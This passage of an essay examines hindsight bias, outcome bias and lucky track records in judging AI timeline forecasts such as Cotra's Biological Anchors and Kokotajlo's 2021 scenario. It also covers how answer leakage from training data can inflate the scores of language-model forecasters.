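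The halving times in Cotra's evidence ranged from 13 to 36 months. The fastest matched the rate at which commercial software for optimisation problems improved over 21 years, which she also cited, but it gives only a 1.9-fold improvement each year. A forecast using that rate would still have had more than half of her error on a logarithmic scale.

So critics can fairly say that she chose a rate near the slow end of her evidence, but not that she should have chosen threefold, although the faster gains that Hernandez and Brown reported for Transformers were a hint. Roese and Vohs similarly distinguish between using later knowledge to decide what to do next, which is sensible, and using it to judge people who didn't have it, which is an error. Anyone building a model today should therefore use the newer rate.

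### Good decisions with bad results

People can also be unfair to a decision-maker without misjudging any probability. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician decides to operate on a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. The operation would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients die from it. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the man lived and −0.05 when he died.

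Across all the matched cases, the students rated decisions 0.70 points higher after a success. This is outcome bias, or judging a decision by its result. It differs from hindsight bias because the students were given the 8% figure and didn't need to estimate it. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), a larger repetition of the study, reports the same effect with 692 participants.

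Cotra's 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 is close to the surgeon's 8%. Suppose a foundation read her forecast in 2020 and made no preparations for an early arrival, although some would have been cheap. That was a poor decision given what it knew, even if transformative AI doesn't arrive until 2060. If it arrives in 2030, observers will probably blame the foundation for trusting a median of 2052, when its mistake was to ignore the 10%. To support his charge about funding, Yudkowsky would therefore need to show how Open Philanthropy treated the early part of the range, not only that the median was late.

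Results are sometimes fair evidence of how good a decision was. Baron and Hershey accept them when the judge doesn't know what the decision-maker knew, or when similar decisions recur often enough for their results to show the true odds. If a forecaster's reasoning is public, a single late forecast shows little about the forecaster, but a long run of them shows more.

### Lucky forecasters

Suppose 1,000 people guess the answers to ten questions, with a 50% chance of getting each one right. Of the 1,024 equally likely sets of guesses, 11 contain at least nine correct answers, so about 11 people will get nine or more right, and there is a 62% chance that somebody will get all ten. Journalists will want to interview these high scorers, who may sincerely believe in their methods but would average only five correct answers on ten new questions.

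In reality some forecasters have skill. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 are right 80% of the time and the rest are guessing. The chance that a skilled person gets at least nine right is

0.8^10 + 10 × 0.8^9 × 0.2 ≈ 0.38

About seven or eight skilled people will achieve an excellent record, along with ten or eleven lucky guessers. Such a record therefore raises the chance that someone is skilled from 2% to about 42%. Most people with excellent records would still have been lucky, and all those with such records would average only a little over six correct answers on the next ten questions.

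Forecasters are more likely to build impressive records by luck when the questions share a cause. If 1,000 people answer ten questions that all depend on whether bigger models keep improving, and half bet that they will, 500 can finish with perfect scores. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) explains how this rewards gambling. Before the American election of 2024, a contestant forecasting the politics of 2025 could treat one candidate's victory as certain and make every other answer fit it. If the odds were even, this gave a 50% chance of an excellent score, while an honest forecaster who allowed for both results would have had a mediocre one. The winner of a 2022 forecasting contest admitted to choosing answers that maximised the chance of winning.

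Selection affects famous AI forecasts in the same way. People examine Kokotajlo's 2021 essay closely because so much of it came true, and few look up the scenarios from that year that failed. They repeat Simon's 1960 sentence about machines doing any work a man can do, and forget duller forecasts that may have been better or worse. A forecaster's next predictions are a fairer test, because readers choose whom to watch before they know the results. For Kokotajlo, that test is *AI 2027*, which he considers harder because it forecasts what happens after AI begins to speed up its own development.

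### What reduces the bias

A written prediction corrects a faulty memory only if someone checks it later. Fischhoff and Beyth also asked students who had made no predictions before Nixon's visits what they would have predicted. About two-thirds of them gave probabilities that were mostly too high for events they thought had happened, compared with three-quarters of those who had made predictions. Making a forecast did not, by itself, visibly protect students from hindsight bias.

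A written record also doesn't show how bold a prediction was, so graders need to compare it with forecasts that other people made at the time. Those forecasts serve the same purpose as the readers in Fischhoff's experiments who weren't told the outcome. The organiser should choose the comparison group before seeing who was right. Otherwise admirers can compare Kokotajlo with superforecasters to make him look brilliant, and critics can choose laboratory staff to make him look ordinary.

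Roese and Vohs find the most consistent evidence for a technique called "consider the opposite", in which people explain how things could have turned out differently. In one experiment, physicians learned the correct diagnosis. Those who first gave a reason why each possible diagnosis might have been right showed less hindsight bias, though still some. A grader of Kokotajlo's essay could similarly ask why useful assistants might not have arrived by 2026. For example, trial-and-reward training might have worked only on games, or companies might have found agents too unreliable to sell.

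Two or three alternatives are enough. In other experiments, people who had to think of ten found it hard, took this as a sign that no other outcome was plausible, and ended up more biased than those who thought of two. Focusing on one turning point can also backfire. Someone who decides that assistants would have come much later without ChatGPT has a satisfying explanation for their timing, and may then see their arrival as even more inevitable.

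Expertise does not reliably protect against hindsight bias. The 1991 analysis of 122 studies linked expertise to less bias, but Roese and Vohs report that a larger analysis in 2004, with a stricter definition of expertise, found no connection.

Hiding the author's name from graders is worth doing because it makes them less likely to favour a famous forecaster, but it doesn't reduce hindsight bias, since they still know what happened. Telling them to "judge it as of 2021" probably won't work either, because Fischhoff's students couldn't disregard an outcome they knew when he asked them to. The ideal judge of how daring a 2021 forecast was would know nothing about later events. Nobody who follows AI meets that condition, but a language model whose training data ends before the forecast might.

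### Language models that already know the answers

Researchers testing AI forecasters rarely want to wait years for results, so they often use questions whose answers are already known. A language model may have learned those answers from its training data, in which case a good score reflects memory rather than foresight. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) gives an example from economics. A model reading a 2021 statement from the US central bank may appear to infer that inflation is about to rise, when its training data described the rise that followed.

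Paleka and colleagues show that the usual precaution, asking only about events after the model's stated training cutoff, isn't safe. A version of OpenAI's GPT-4o gave its cutoff as October 2023 and produced no date for a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that year. When told in its instructions that the cutoff was November, it gave the correct date, 15 November. The researchers concede that it might have guessed, because newspapers in October had discussed a November visit.

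Forecasting systems that search the web can also pick up later information, even when a filter admits only old pages. Website owners update pages without changing the date, and search engines rank old pages by what matters now. A search for "jan 6", limited to pages from before 2020, returned results about American politics, although the date had no strong connection with politics until the attack on the Capitol in 2021.

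The choice of questions can also reveal the answer. If a test given to a model in 2025 includes only questions that have already resolved, and one asks whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, the answer must be no, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset, and at least 10% in another, had this kind of flaw. If a system answers 10% of the questions perfectly for this reason and has a Brier score of 0.20 on the rest, its overall score will be 0.18.

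A model can also match human forecasters by copying them. Since May 2023, for instance, people on the prediction market Manifold had been betting on whether AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. A model with access to their odds could do as well as they did without any forecasting ability.

Paleka and colleagues show that such leaks could have inflated published scores, but not that they did. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) notes that hiding the dates from the model is not enough, because the answers may still be stored in its parameters. The safest test is to ask the model about future events and wait for the outcomes. A quicker test is to use a model released before the events, provided that nobody has since updated it or its instructions. Researchers can also compare versions of one model with different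 training cutoffs, as in *Reading or Remembering?*, to see whether it does better on outcomes that its training data could have contained.

Hindsight bias also affects current models when they grade old AI forecasts. Such a model can help check whether a predicted event happened, since that requires later knowledge. But its rating of how bold the prediction was in 2021 is unreliable, because its training data includes years of later commentary. A model trained only on text from before August 2021 would provide a cleaner baseline, though an easy one to beat if it forecasts badly.

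### Hindsight as an excuse

Forecasters can also use hindsight bias as an excuse. Roese and Vohs suggest that when people feel responsible for a failure, they tend to claim that they could never have seen it coming, which clears them of blame. A defender of *Biological Anchors* could likewise argue that critics know the true rate of algorithmic progress only because they have seen later data.

This defence applies to the exact number, but not to how narrow Cotra's range was. Nostalgebraist had already objected to her reliance on one paper about image classifiers, and she had admitted how little time she spent on the question. Neither point depended on later data, and together they gave her good reason in 2020 to allow for much faster progress, even if nobody could have known then that the rate was threefold.

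A critic of Cotra's forecast deserves credit for giving a reason that she could have checked at the time and that later evidence supported. Being right isn't enough, because some people then expected AI sooner than she did and others expected it later, so someone was going to be right by luck whichever way she erred. The objection about image classifiers meets this standard, since researchers who measured language models did find faster progress. Yudkowsky's critique meets it only in part. He didn't need hindsight to call her date too late and her anchors unsound, but the new way of building AI that he expected has not clearly arrived.
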